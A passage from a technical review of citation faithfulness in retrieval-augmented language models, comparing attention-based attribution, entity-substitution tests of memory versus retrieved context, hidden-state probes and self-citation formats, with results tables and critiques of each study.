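Much of the task is string matching. The larger models were most accurate at the input layer, where a token's representation depends only on which token it is. Phukan and colleagues excluded that layer from their results because repeated phrases have the same representation there.

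Later researchers got lower scores on Veri-gran. Ding and colleagues reached 64.5% with Llama 2 7B. Xiao and colleagues reached 69–71% with Mistral 7B and 60–62% with Yi 6B, depending on the number of anchors and the window size. They had to choose these settings themselves because the original paper didn't give them, which may partly explain the lower scores.

Phukan and colleagues used hidden states from models that had not written the answers in these datasets. The results therefore show that hidden states are good for matching a phrase to its source, but they can't show what a model relied on when it wrote an answer. Qi and colleagues raise a related objection, that similarity between representations doesn't capture how the context affects generation. Phukan and colleagues also tested mainly copied phrases, although they report promising results on artificial paraphrases.

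### From average attention to a single head

Attention weights take almost as little computation to obtain as hidden states. Ding and colleagues averaged the weights across all heads in one middle layer and, for each answer token, kept the two passage tokens with the most attention. They discarded isolated matches, which are often punctuation, and combined the rest in a union like MIRAGE's.

For single phrases, the method also uses a grammar parser. A decoder-only model reads from left to right, so when it writes "one" in "The company earned one million dollars in 2012", it hasn't yet produced the rest of the amount or the year. The parser links "one" to the verb and the rest of its clause, and the method adds the sources of those words to the sources for "one". With Qwen2, this raised accuracy from 79% to 93% on QuoteSum and from 71% to 85% on Veri-gran.

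They also compared citations for whole sentences, where the parser makes no difference. The table gives F1 under ALCE's scoring.

| Citations | Qwen2 7B, ELI5 | Qwen2 7B, ASQA | LLaMA 2 7B, ELI5 | LLaMA 2 7B, ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 30.6 | 55.3 | 17.4 | 53.6 |
| Gradients, as in MIRAGE's second step | 24.7 | 42.9 | 27.6 | 29.5 |
| Hidden states | 23.4 | 29.8 | 17.0 | 27.1 |
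| Attention | 33.6 | 56.1 | 27.5 | 57.0 |

With Qwen2, the gradient method produced worse citations than the model itself did, which suggests that MIRAGE's success with Zephyr may not carry over to other models. But this experiment didn't test the full MIRAGE pipeline. Ding and colleagues apparently traced every token in a sentence instead of only the context-sensitive ones, and they kept the top 3 passage tokens for each. Both choices add citations, and on ELI5 the gradient method had higher recall than Qwen2's own citations but much lower precision, at 18.9 compared with 30.1.

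The 27.6 for LLaMA 2 is also Qi and colleagues' published result. In their experiment, LLaMA 2's own citations scored 26.0, compared with 17.4 in this table. Since the same model and dataset can give such different baselines, the apparent ten-point gain isn't reliable.

Later methods weight each attention head separately, as AT2 by Cohen-Wang and colleagues does, or select only a few heads, instead of averaging all the heads in a layer. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) looked for the components that cause a model to answer from its context and found a small set of heads that already attended to the source of the answer. Its algorithm, ATTNATTRIB, obtains citations from these heads in an ordinary forward pass.

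*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, uses only one attention head. It builds on research into retrieval heads, a small group of heads that concentrate on relevant text in a long context. Earlier researchers found that disabling them badly damaged a model's recall of that text.

To choose the head, the method has the model answer questions about 200 documents, half in English and half in Chinese. A separate embedding model, which compares texts by representing them as vectors, matches each clause of an answer to the most similar source sentence. A head scores well if its attention falls on the matched sentence, and loses points if its attention concentrates on one sentence when no source sentence is similar enough to the clause.

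The model then answers new questions without any instruction to cite. For each clause $i$, the method computes the share $A_{ij}$ of the head's attention that goes to source sentence $j$. It considers every sentence whose share is more than half of the largest one, and cites it if

$$A_{ij} - U_i > -0.7, \qquad U_i = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

Here $M$ is the number of source sentences, and $U_i$ measures how widely the attention is spread, from 0 when one sentence gets all of it to 1 when all sentences get equal shares. Suppose there are 100 source sentences. If one gets half of the attention and the others share the rest equally, $U_i$ is 0.65 and the score is −0.15, so the method cites that sentence. If all 100 get equal attention, the score is −0.99 and the clause gets no citation.

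The next table shows average citation F1 on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions and summaries for long documents in English and Chinese. GPT-4o judged the citations. The matching method uses the same embedding model to find a source for each clause after the language model has answered.

| Model | Written by the model | Matched afterwards | One attention head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.3 | 65.8 | 82.7 |
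| Qwen3 8B | 56.9 | 67.5 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| LongCite-8B, trained to cite | 72.0 | not tested | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.6 | 68.2 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | not tested | not tested |

The head scored 15 to 18 points higher than the embedding model that helped to select it, so it seems to contain information that text similarity misses. The rule for leaving clauses uncited explains only a small part of the gap, since Qwen2.5 still scored 78.9 without the rule. Using more heads didn't help, and averaging the top ten lowered the score to 81.2.

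Reading citations from attention also leaves the answer unchanged. When the prompt asked for citations, the correctness score fell from 78.2 to 69.4 for GPT-4o and from 60.2 to 52.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, but it rose slightly for Qwen3 8B.

Van Dort and Heuss found that many heads and layers together determine whether Llama 3.1 8B writes a citation. This is consistent with the success of a single head, because a head can attend to the right sentence without controlling whether the model cites it.

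GPT-4o gives half marks for partial support and full recall to uncited sentences that only introduce or connect ideas, while ALCE gives both a recall of 0. An F1 above 80 therefore doesn't mean these citations are twice as good as MIRAGE's. The paper also claims to recover the evidence a model used, but its experiments don't show this. It chose the head for pointing to similar sentences and scored the citations for support, without removing the cited sentences to see whether the answer changed.

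The results also need independent confirmation because the submission's limitations section discusses merging fine-tuned models, which has nothing to do with citations and seems to belong to a different paper. The method has been tried only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the strongest models in the table, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, appear only as baselines.

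## Telling retrieved context from the model's memory

A model that has memorised a fact can state it with or without a passage that contains it. Its memory acts like a second copy of the passage that editing the prompt cannot remove. As in the pandas example, removing the passage changes little, whether the model ignored it or read the answer there but could have recalled it anyway.

To find out which source a model follows, researchers create situations in which memory and passage lead to different answers.

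### Changing the answer in the passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used entity substitution to test whether a model relies on a passage or on its memory. They replaced the answer in the passage with another name, date or number. For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". A model that answers "Taiwan" is following the passage, while one that still answers "Germany" is relying on memory.

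They summarised the results with the memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ is how often it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original 20 times out of 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/70, or 0.29. The ratio excludes answers that are neither the original nor the substitute, which were common. Models trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute more than half of the time, and returned to the original answer in up to 20% of cases. For models trained on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, that figure reached 75%. The ratio also rose with size in T5 models from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

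These models are old, and many of the test answers appeared in their training data. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted answers to the training data, the models almost stopped giving memorised answers. Reliance on memory therefore depends heavily on how a model was trained.

A low memorisation ratio doesn't show that passages override a model's memory. Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly when given the original passage, but it might have taken those answers from the passage without having them in memory. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) similarly warns that a model with a very low ratio may never have learned the original answer.

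The method also requires changing every copy of the answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that models tended to give the original answer when only some of their passages contained the substitute. When the answer was replaced in all the passages, 2–15% of the models' answers still came from memory by this measure.

### Citations for remembered facts

*Cited but Unused*, by Abbas, Zia and Windridge, applies entity substitution to answers with citations. The test has four steps:

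1. A model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. Software finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
3. The software replaces that number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers again. The claim counts as contextual if the model gives the false number, and as parametric if it repeats the original one.

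If the new answer contains neither number, the researchers discard the case. This happened in 19–24% of cases.

For example, when asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5 7B named Jerry Reed and dated the film to 1977. It cited three of the edited passages, although they gave the year as 1952. When asked about the first iPhone, the model answered 1967, the year in the edited passages.

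The table shows the results for 800 questions from ASQA. The column for contextual claims leaves out answers that objected to the edited passages.

| Model | Decided claims | Parametric | Parametric claims with a citation | Contextual claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
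| Qwen2.5 7B | 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89–100% of parametric claims carried a citation, about the same share as contextual claims. A citation is therefore almost no evidence that a model used the passages.

The parametric rate rises with size among the Qwen models, but the uncertainty ranges for the three largest overlap. The model family seems to matter at least as much, since Llama's rate is almost twice that of the Qwen model closest in size. All of these rates are lower than most that Wallat and colleagues found with a different test. On ELI5 and QAMPARI, Qwen2.5 7B had rates of 4.5% and 2.4%, but these rates are based on only four and three parametric claims, respectively.

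The rates also depend on how far the false year is from the true one.

| Distance from the true year | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years (used in the main results) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their test partly measures resistance to contradictory evidence, which can be reasonable, as when a model refuses to date a film to the nineteenth century. They consider the smallest change the best approximation to a test of where a claim came from. The rate also depends on the prompt. With Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 5.4% with no sample answers to 12.6% with four.

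The test labels the second answer, and applying that label to the first assumes that the model drew on the same source both times. A model might answer from memory when the passages agree with its memory but follow the passages when they don't. The test would label such a claim contextual, so it could understate how often models answer from memory in ordinary use. The label also covers only the number. In the *Smokey and the Bandit* example, the date came from memory, but Jerry Reed's name may well have come from the cited passages.

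### Titles left unedited and answers that object

Abbas and colleagues first ran the test without editing the passages' titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text. A model that answered 2016 might have taken the year from the title, but the answer counted as parametric.

The problem emerged when people labelled 97 cases without seeing the existing labels. They disagreed with 18 of those labels, in 15 cases because the true number was still visible in a title or the question. Depending on the model and dataset, this was true of 31–95% of the cases labelled parametric. Correcting the error lowered the parametric rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. On QAMPARI, the rate fell from 16.2% to 2.4%.

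Other studies that use entity substitution may have the same flaw. Even the corrected test can't remove every clue. For example, if a passage gives an actor's birth year and his age when a film came out, the model could work out the film's true date.

Qwen2.5 14B, the largest Qwen model, also produced a kind of answer the researchers hadn't planned for. When the edited passages said that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, its answer gave that date but added that the dates seemed too high and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues found 140 answers in which the model gave the false number, stated the true one and objected to the source. These made up about a quarter of its cases, while no other model produced more than five. It produced 43 such objections even when the false year was only 2–5 years off.

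They count these answers as contextual because the model repeated the passages' content. Leaving them out would raise the model's parametric rate from 13.3% to 20%. In a later check of 120 answers by this model, a majority of the three annotators disagreed with the test's label on 20. The test had labeled 18 of those contextual where the annotators chose parametric, mostly because the model had followed the passage while objecting to it. Such an answer draws on both sources, so neither label alone describes it well.

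### Finding remembered claims without editing the passages

A working RAG system can't edit its passages and regenerate every answer. Abbas and colleagues therefore compared ten ways of scoring a claim that don't require this, and checked how well each separated parametric from contextual claims. The table gives the AUROC for eight of the methods, averaged over the six models. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random parametric claim above a random contextual one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

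| Method | What it measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level change in entropy | How much context changes the model's uncertainty at the disputed number | 0.79 |
| Token-level Jensen–Shannon divergence | How much context changes the distribution at the disputed number | 0.79 |
| ConSens | How much context changes the probability of the whole sentence | 0.70 |
| Sufficiency | How well the cited passages alone preserve the sentence's probability | 0.67 |
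| Leave-one-out | The largest effect of removing one passage | 0.61 |
| Necessity | The effect of removing the cited passages | 0.59 |
| Entailment model | Whether any passage supports the claim | 0.51 |
| TrustMargin | How the likelihoods favour memory or passages | 0.46 |

The two best methods compare the model's predictions with and without context at the number itself. Averaging over the dozen or so tokens in a sentence dilutes the effect on the number. ContextCite did no better than leave-one-out on Qwen2.5 7B, with an AUROC of 0.51 using 64 random removals per claim.

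None of the 35 parametric claims by Qwen2.5 7B cited a passage containing the number in the claim, compared with 96.5% of the cited contextual claims. A good entailment model should have separated the two groups easily, but this one gave the parametric claims higher support on average, 0.33 against 0.21, apparently because it missed the differences between numbers. Abbas and colleagues attribute the failure to models answering from memory and picking passages that agree with what they have written. Their explanation is convincing for ordinary use but not for this result, because the edited passages contradict the parametric claims.

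Knowing in advance which number is disputed also raises the token-level scores in the table. When Abbas and colleagues instead scored every number in Qwen2.5 7B's answers and took the most suspicious one, AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The method ranked the disputed number first in 51% of answers, compared with 26% by chance.

### Knowing a fact and using it

Most of the information in the token-level contrast comes from the run without context. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Entropy at the disputed number gave an AUROC close to 0.5 for five of the six models when the context was in the prompt, and between 0.61 and 0.83 when it was not. If a model has memorised a year, its entropy there is low even without the passage. With the passage in the prompt, entropy is about equally low for a year the model knows only from the passage.

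The method can therefore identify facts stored in the model, which isn't the same as identifying facts the model took from memory when it answered. Abbas and colleagues divided Qwen2.5 7B's claims by whether the model could produce the number without any passages.

| Could the model produce the number without passages? | Parametric | Contextual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 29 | 191 | 220 |
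| No | 6 | 199 | 205 |

A parametric claim was more than four times as likely when the model had the number in memory, which is why the contrast works at all. But in 191 of 220 cases, the model had the number in memory and still followed the edited passages. Among claims already in the model's memory, AUROC fell to 0.65. Readers most need to know the source of these claims, because either the passages or the model's memory could have produced them.

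Whether such a detector is worth using depends on its precision, the share of flagged claims that are parametric. Let a false flag cost 1 and a missed parametric claim cost $c$. A correct flag then saves $c$, so with precision $p$ the average gain per flag is

$$pc - (1 - p) = p(1 + c) - 1$$

This is positive only if $p > 1/(1+c)$. If the two mistakes are equally bad, precision has to exceed 0.5. The highest precision Abbas and colleagues reached was 0.45, for Qwen2.5 14B. A high base rate raised that figure, since about one claim in five was parametric once they left out the objecting answers.

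A missed parametric claim may well be worse than a false flag, which only makes someone check a sound citation. If a miss counts three times as much as a false flag, the required precision falls to 0.25. Flagging then reduced the total weighted error by 32% for Qwen2.5 14B, by 7% and 3% for two other models, and not at all for the remaining three. The detector might therefore be useful where undisclosed reliance on memory is especially harmful, but it can't reliably label individual citations.

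### Teaching a model the facts first

Entity substitution can create a conflict, but researchers usually don't know what a model learned in training. To control this, Trinh and colleagues taught facts to Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B by fine-tuning them on cybersecurity texts. Fine-tuning raised the two smaller models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions asked without context, from 42% to 77% for Llama and from 54% to 97% for Qwen3 8B.

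Each of their 1,987 test questions came with six passages in random order. Three came from the training texts and three from texts that the model had not seen during fine-tuning. Trinh and colleagues ran ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM on each model before and after fine-tuning, and compared the two rankings of the passages with rank-biased overlap:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1 - \rho)\sum_{d \ge 1} \rho^{\,d-1} A_d$$

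$A_d$ is the share of the top $d$ passages that the two rankings have in common. With $\rho = 0.5$, half of the weight goes to whether both rankings put the same passage first. Identical rankings score close to 1.

The scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random rankings of six passages would score 0.31 to 0.33 on average, so some rankings from before and after fine-tuning agreed little more than chance. Part of the shift may have causes other than learning the facts, since any fine-tuning changes a model and ContextCite removes passages at random. A control model fine-tuned on unrelated text would show how much of the shift came from learning the facts.

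Trinh and colleagues also turned the scores into source labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they counted a passage as a contextual source if it received more than an equal share of the total score, and as covered by memory otherwise. For the other two methods, they compared each score with how well the model could recover the answer without context. They used only questions that the model had learned, through fine-tuning, to answer without context. At best, 52% of the labels were correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

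The failure isn't surprising, because the labelling rule treats a low score as a sign of memory even when the passage is irrelevant. The correct labels are also debatable, because they record whether a passage was in the training texts, not whether the model used it. Trinh and colleagues say the questions and answers came from the training data too. If so, the model may have memorised the answers directly, and none of the six passages, seen or unseen, would matter much.

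The standard removal tests can't detect the shift in scores. Top-$k$ drop and LDS both compare attribution scores with the effect of removing passages from the same model's prompt. Suppose removing a passage lowers the answer's log-probability by 1.5 before fine-tuning and by 0.02 afterwards. A leave-one-out score also falls from 1.5 to 0.02, so it matches the test both times. On Llama 3 8B, ContextCite had an LDS of 0.87 to 0.97 on three datasets, but its rankings before and after fine-tuning had an overlap of only 0.42.

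Trinh and colleagues' own combined score, which includes ranking consistency and the effect of passages on accuracy, ranked the attribution methods differently from drop and LDS, especially on the Qwen models. But they calculated the combined score on the cybersecurity questions, and drop and LDS on general questions and news, so the datasets may explain some of the difference.

### Should a known passage keep its score?

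Trinh and colleagues treat the shift as an error. They argue that a passage that contributes to an answer still contributes when the model has also memorised the fact. This is reasonable for someone choosing evidence to show a reader, since the pandas documentation, for example, is just as useful to the reader when the model has memorised it.

It is much less convincing as a claim about influence. If a model needed a passage before fine-tuning but not afterwards, the passage's effect on that model has changed, and an attribution method that reported the same score both times would miss the change.

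A method can also easily achieve consistency without measuring contribution. An entailment model that compares passages with the answer doesn't use the language model's internals, so it would rank the passages identically before and after fine-tuning if the answer stayed the same. A search engine could do the same and might also find passages that improve accuracy, the other part of Trinh and colleagues' combined score. Their test is therefore better suited to finding useful evidence than to finding what a model used.

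A report would be clearer if it separated whether the passage supports the claim, how much removing the passage changes the output, and whether the model can produce the claim without it. The pandas page supports the claim, but removing it changes the output very little, and the model can produce the claim without it. These answers wouldn't establish which source the model used, but they would keep readers from assuming that a low score means the passage is irrelevant.

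### A probe trained on answers with one source

A different approach is to look for signs of the source in a model's hidden states. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. They wanted training examples with only one available source, so that the label would be certain without a conflict between sources.

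Their procedure, AttriWiki, starts with a Wikipedia passage and a name that appears in it. Three different prompts test whether the model can produce the name without the passage. If it can, GPT-4o-mini removes the name from the passage, so the model has to complete the text from memory. If it can't, the name stays, so the model has to take it from the passage. The probe then calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot \bar h + b), \qquad \bar h = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell h_\ell$$

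where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state in layer $\ell$, the weights $\alpha_\ell$ show how much each layer counts, and $p$ is the probability that the answer came from memory.

On Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, this probe reached a macro F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 from the first generated token and 0.94 to 0.96 from the last token of the name. A slightly larger classifier reached 0.96. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording contains some of the information needed to tell context from memory, but not most of it.

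The probe's accuracy was also between 0.92 and 0.99 on two other datasets, SQuAD and WebQuestions. But SQuAD always supplies a passage with the answer and WebQuestions never supplies a passage, so a classifier that only checked for a relevant passage could do well on both.

Brink and colleagues tested for such shortcuts. When they paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, the probe still labelled 92% of the answers as parametric. When they put the correct answer into an unrelated passage, the probe's score fell to 0.72 and the larger classifier's fell to 0.54. The simple probe therefore does not rely only on whether the answer appears in the passage, though this clearly affects its score.

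It is still hard to tell which source a model used when its memory and the passage both contain the answer. The probe labelled 87.1% of these answers as contextual, and Brink and colleagues conclude that models usually rely on the passage when both sources are available. However, the experiment does not show whether those labels were right. In the training data, the passage contained the answer in every contextual example and in none of the parametric ones. The probe may therefore have learned to detect whether the passage contains the answer, which would also lead it to label most of these cases contextual.

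Stronger evidence comes from conflicts, where the model's answer reveals the source. On a set of false statements that contradicted what the models had learned, the probe scored 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for an earlier probe trained on conflicts. This shows that hidden states can contain information about the source even when the context is in the prompt. Abbas and colleagues found almost no such information in the output probabilities when the context was in the prompt, but they didn't test hidden states. The source may be easier to detect in a conflict, however, because the hidden state already points towards one of two different answers.

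Brink and colleagues also found that using the wrong source made mistakes more likely. Relying on an irrelevant passage when the answer was in the model's memory raised the error rate by up to about 70%, while relying on memory when the answer was only in the passage raised it by about 30%. Many answers were wrong even when the model used the right source.

### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

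*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang et al., 2024) measures reliance on retrieved context and on the model's memory separately, in different parts of the model. Its aim is to detect hallucinations, which the paper defines as statements that accurate retrieved passages contradict or don't support.

The external context score measures how closely a generated token matches the context that an attention head attends to. For each head, it averages the final hidden states of the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention, then calculates the cosine similarity between that average and the generated token's hidden state. The parametric knowledge score is based on the idea that feed-forward layers store facts. It uses the logit lens to turn the hidden states before and after a feed-forward layer into token probabilities, then measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions.

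ReDeEP combines the scores of selected layers $F$ and heads $A$ into a hallucination score for each token:

$$H = \alpha \sum_{\ell \in F} P^{\ell} - \beta \sum_{(\ell,h) \in A} E^{\ell,h}$$

$P$ is the parametric knowledge score, $E$ is the external context score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive coefficients fitted by regression. A token gets a high score when the feed-forward layers change the prediction a lot and the attended context resembles the output only slightly.

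In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. The table shows how well ReDeEP detected hallucinations in RAGTruth, a dataset of human-labeled RAG responses. ReDeEP has versions for single tokens and for longer chunks of text, and the table gives the better version's result for each model.

| Model | ReDeEP, AUROC | Best other method, AUROC |
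|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The improvements here are small, but they were larger for the two Llama 2 models on a second dataset. *InterpDetect* (2025) and *SEReDeEP* (2025) have since built on the same two scores.

The labels only record whether a response is supported, so these results don't show that ReDeEP can identify the source of an answer. A response counts as a hallucination if the model uses the passage but misreads a revenue figure as profit, while a correct answer from memory that agrees with the passage does not. ReDeEP could classify both correctly without identifying the source of either.

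It is also doubtful that the parametric score measures the use of stored facts. A feed-forward layer can change the prediction by processing information from the passage, and the score includes that change too. Sun and colleagues call their scores proxies. They also found that the feed-forward layers added less "parametric knowledge" when the model knew the correct answer than when it hallucinated. A high score may therefore reflect interference or uncertainty more than memory.

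### Letting a model cite its own knowledge

In *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) let the model declare the source instead of trying to infer it themselves. In their format, RAEL, a model reviews the retrieved documents and its own knowledge, lists its references and then answers. Each reference is either an extract from a document or a statement from memory with a confidence score.

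One question asks for the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. According to the retrieved document, it was signed in Maastricht, in the Netherlands. The model cites this extract, then adds its own reference, with a confidence of 0.8, stating that the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam. A reader can see which step the document supports, whereas an ordinary citation might attach the document to the whole answer.

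Shen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models to do this on examples written by GPT-4o. To set the target confidence, they had the model write several short documents from memory and calculated the share that contained the correct answer. When the correct answer was in the model's memory but not in any retrieved document, the 8-billion-parameter model was 49% accurate with prompting alone and 62% accurate after training. For the 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 57% to 76%.

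In the same setting, the references from memory supported the statements that cited them 73% and 90% of the time. These rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model writes both the reference and the statement. The confidence scores are more informative, since they differed from the actual accuracy of the references by about 0.1 on average.

The labels can be wrong. Shen and colleagues looked at questions that the model couldn't answer from memory but that a retrieved document answered. After training, 5.4% of the references labeled as remembered contained the answer for the smaller model, and 10.5% for the larger one. With prompting alone, the figures were 14.3% and 11.1%. In these cases, the model had apparently rewritten the document and presented it as remembered.

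Shen and colleagues didn't measure the opposite mistake, in which a model remembers the answer and then extracts a passage that agrees with it. RAEL would label this reference as external, and the extract would be accurate. Editing the document and asking again, as Abbas and colleagues did, could show whether the model changes its answer or keeps the remembered one and still cites the document.

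## Whether attribution-based citations are more faithful than self-citations

The main reason to expect attribution-based citations to be more faithful is that they come from the process that produced the claim, whereas a self-citation is another predicted token, which the model can generate to match a claim it has already made. Patching experiments by van Dort and Heuss support this expectation, because they suggest that answering and citing are partly separate processes. Qi and colleagues consider methods like MIRAGE "intrinsically more faithful" than entailment models because these methods use information that contributes to the prediction.

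But access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a faithful score. Gradients can be close to zero for a passage the model relied on, and attention can be high for a passage that had no effect. Qi and colleagues accept that the most faithful method would remove every possible combination of context elements, which is impractical for long contexts. They also accept that the faithfulness of methods that need less computation varies between models and tasks, and say they weren't trying to show that MIRAGE is the most faithful method.

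A citation marker that the model writes itself can also be faithful, because the model predicts it from internal states that may still contain information about where a fact came from. Training can strengthen the link between the marker and the source, as SelfCite's removal-based reward tries to do. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether attribution-based citations are more faithful.

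### A definition of a faithful citation

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) defines a citation as faithful if the cited document is among those the model retrieved, supports the claim, and had a causal effect on the claim. This is stricter than requiring only that the document influenced the output, because it excludes passages that the model used but misread.

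A post-rationalised citation can also be incorrect. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers Berlin from memory. It might then cite a document about Berlin's nightlife just because the document contains the word "Berlin".

Wallat and colleagues don't claim to have a complete test of causal effect. They propose two conditions that any faithful citation should meet:

- If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or arrive at it in another way.
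- If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

They tested only the condition about irrelevant documents. Testing the other condition would require observing how the model reached its answer, which they think current techniques can't do.

### Planting the answer in the wrong passage

The experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, with 1,444 questions from Natural Questions and five Wikipedia passages per question. Cohere's procedure has the model predict which passages are relevant, choose which ones to cite, write an answer without citations, and then write one with citations. In 820 answers, the model cited every passage it had chosen, and in 522 it cited only some of them.

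Command R+ attaches citations to short phrases (median length four tokens). When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it cited two passages for the phrase "Carl Weathers". Wallat and colleagues added that phrase to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, put the passage in the prompt and asked again. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the two original ones.

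They repeated this with three kinds of passage and counted only the trials in which the original phrase appeared in the new answer.

| Passage that received the phrase | Trials | Phrase appeared again | Altered passage cited | Share of repeated phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, retrieved for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant but not cited before | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
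| Cited before for a different phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The abstract reports this as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". The 57% is a share of the trials in which someone had tampered with a passage and the model then repeated the phrase, not an estimate of how many citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. Out of all 702 trials with relevant passages, the share is 39%.

The result depends on the altered passages not containing the claim. Readers can't learn who played Apollo Creed from a name added to the end of Nixon's speech, but a name added to a passage about the film might come close to telling them. To check, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered passage in each case where it had cited one. It produced the original phrase in 14–21% of cases, compared with 30–41% when it had only the passages it had originally cited. They conclude that most altered passages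 didn't contain the claim. Even with the original passages, the model produced the phrase less than half the time, a sign that its answers were unstable.

The experiment is good evidence that Command R+ chooses citations partly by matching words, especially in passages on the right topic. It is weaker evidence that the model answers from memory. In the *Rocky* example, the model may have read the name in the two original passages, cited them faithfully and then added a third citation because the name matched. The third citation also fails the definition because a passage about Nixon doesn't support the claim, and a good entailment model should reject it. The experiment therefore mostly found incorrect citations, whereas post-rationalisation is most worrying when the citation is correct and nobody can see the problem.

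An attribution method might fail this test too. An extra copy of "Carl Weathers" in the prompt could make the model more likely to generate the name, and MIRAGE might then cite the Nixon passage, much as it cited a passage for having "Science ABC" in its title. Wallat and colleagues tested only self-citations, so their result doesn't show that attribution would have done better.

### Why another test found much lower rates

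*Cited but Unused* changed a number in the passages, asked again, and found that 1.2–15.7% of claims came from memory. Its appendix gives three reasons for the gap between this result and that of Wallat and colleagues. The most important is that Wallat and colleagues looked for citations to passages that don't support the claim, while the number test detects answers that don't depend on the passages.

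The same answer can pass one test and fail the other. A model that takes "Carl Weathers" from two passages but also cites Nixon's speech fails the planted-phrase test, even though its answer came from the context. It would pass that test if it generated the name from its parameters and cited only a passage that supports it, although the citation would be a post-rationalisation.

Another reason is that the 57% comes from a condition designed to provoke bad citations. The appendix's remaining reason, which it calls the most consequential, is that the number test's rates were too high until its designers edited the passage titles as well. This is the least convincing reason, because it can't explain the results of Wallat and colleagues, who didn't replace any numbers. The difference in models may matter more, since *Cited but Unused* tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters.

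The number test also produced some evidence for self-citations. When the four models above 1.5 billion parameters followed the edited passages, 86–99.5% of their claims cited a passage that contained the false number. The citations were therefore usually reasonable when the answer came from the context. But the test replaced every copy of the original number with the same false one, so it can't show whether the model cited the passage it took the number from.

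### Seven influential passages without a citation

Removing passages one at a time can show whether a model left a source out of its citations. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) built a system that records whether an answer is correct, whether its citations match the documents the dataset marks as evidence, and whether removing each passage changes the output. They ran it on 7,405 HotpotQA questions with Qwen2.5 3B. The model answered 54% correctly, and its citations had an average F1 of 72% against the marked documents.

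Faizan and Alharthi turned off the removal test for that run because it would have required running the model about 11 times per question. Their evidence on influence comes from one question, whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two passages that HotpotQA marks as evidence. Faizan and Alharthi then removed each of the ten retrieved passages in turn. They classified one of the two cited passages as having little influence and seven of the eight uncited passages as influential. They suggest that passages about other American filmmakers reinforced the answer.

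Their software didn't provide token probabilities, so they had the model write a new answer after each removal and compared the text. The influence score for passage $r_i$ was

$$\phi(r_i) = 0.8\,\Delta a + 0.2\,\Delta c$$

where $\Delta a$ is the share of words that the two answers don't have in common, out of all the words in either, and $\Delta c$ is the same measure for their citations. A passage counted as influential if its score was at least the median for that question, subject to a minimum.

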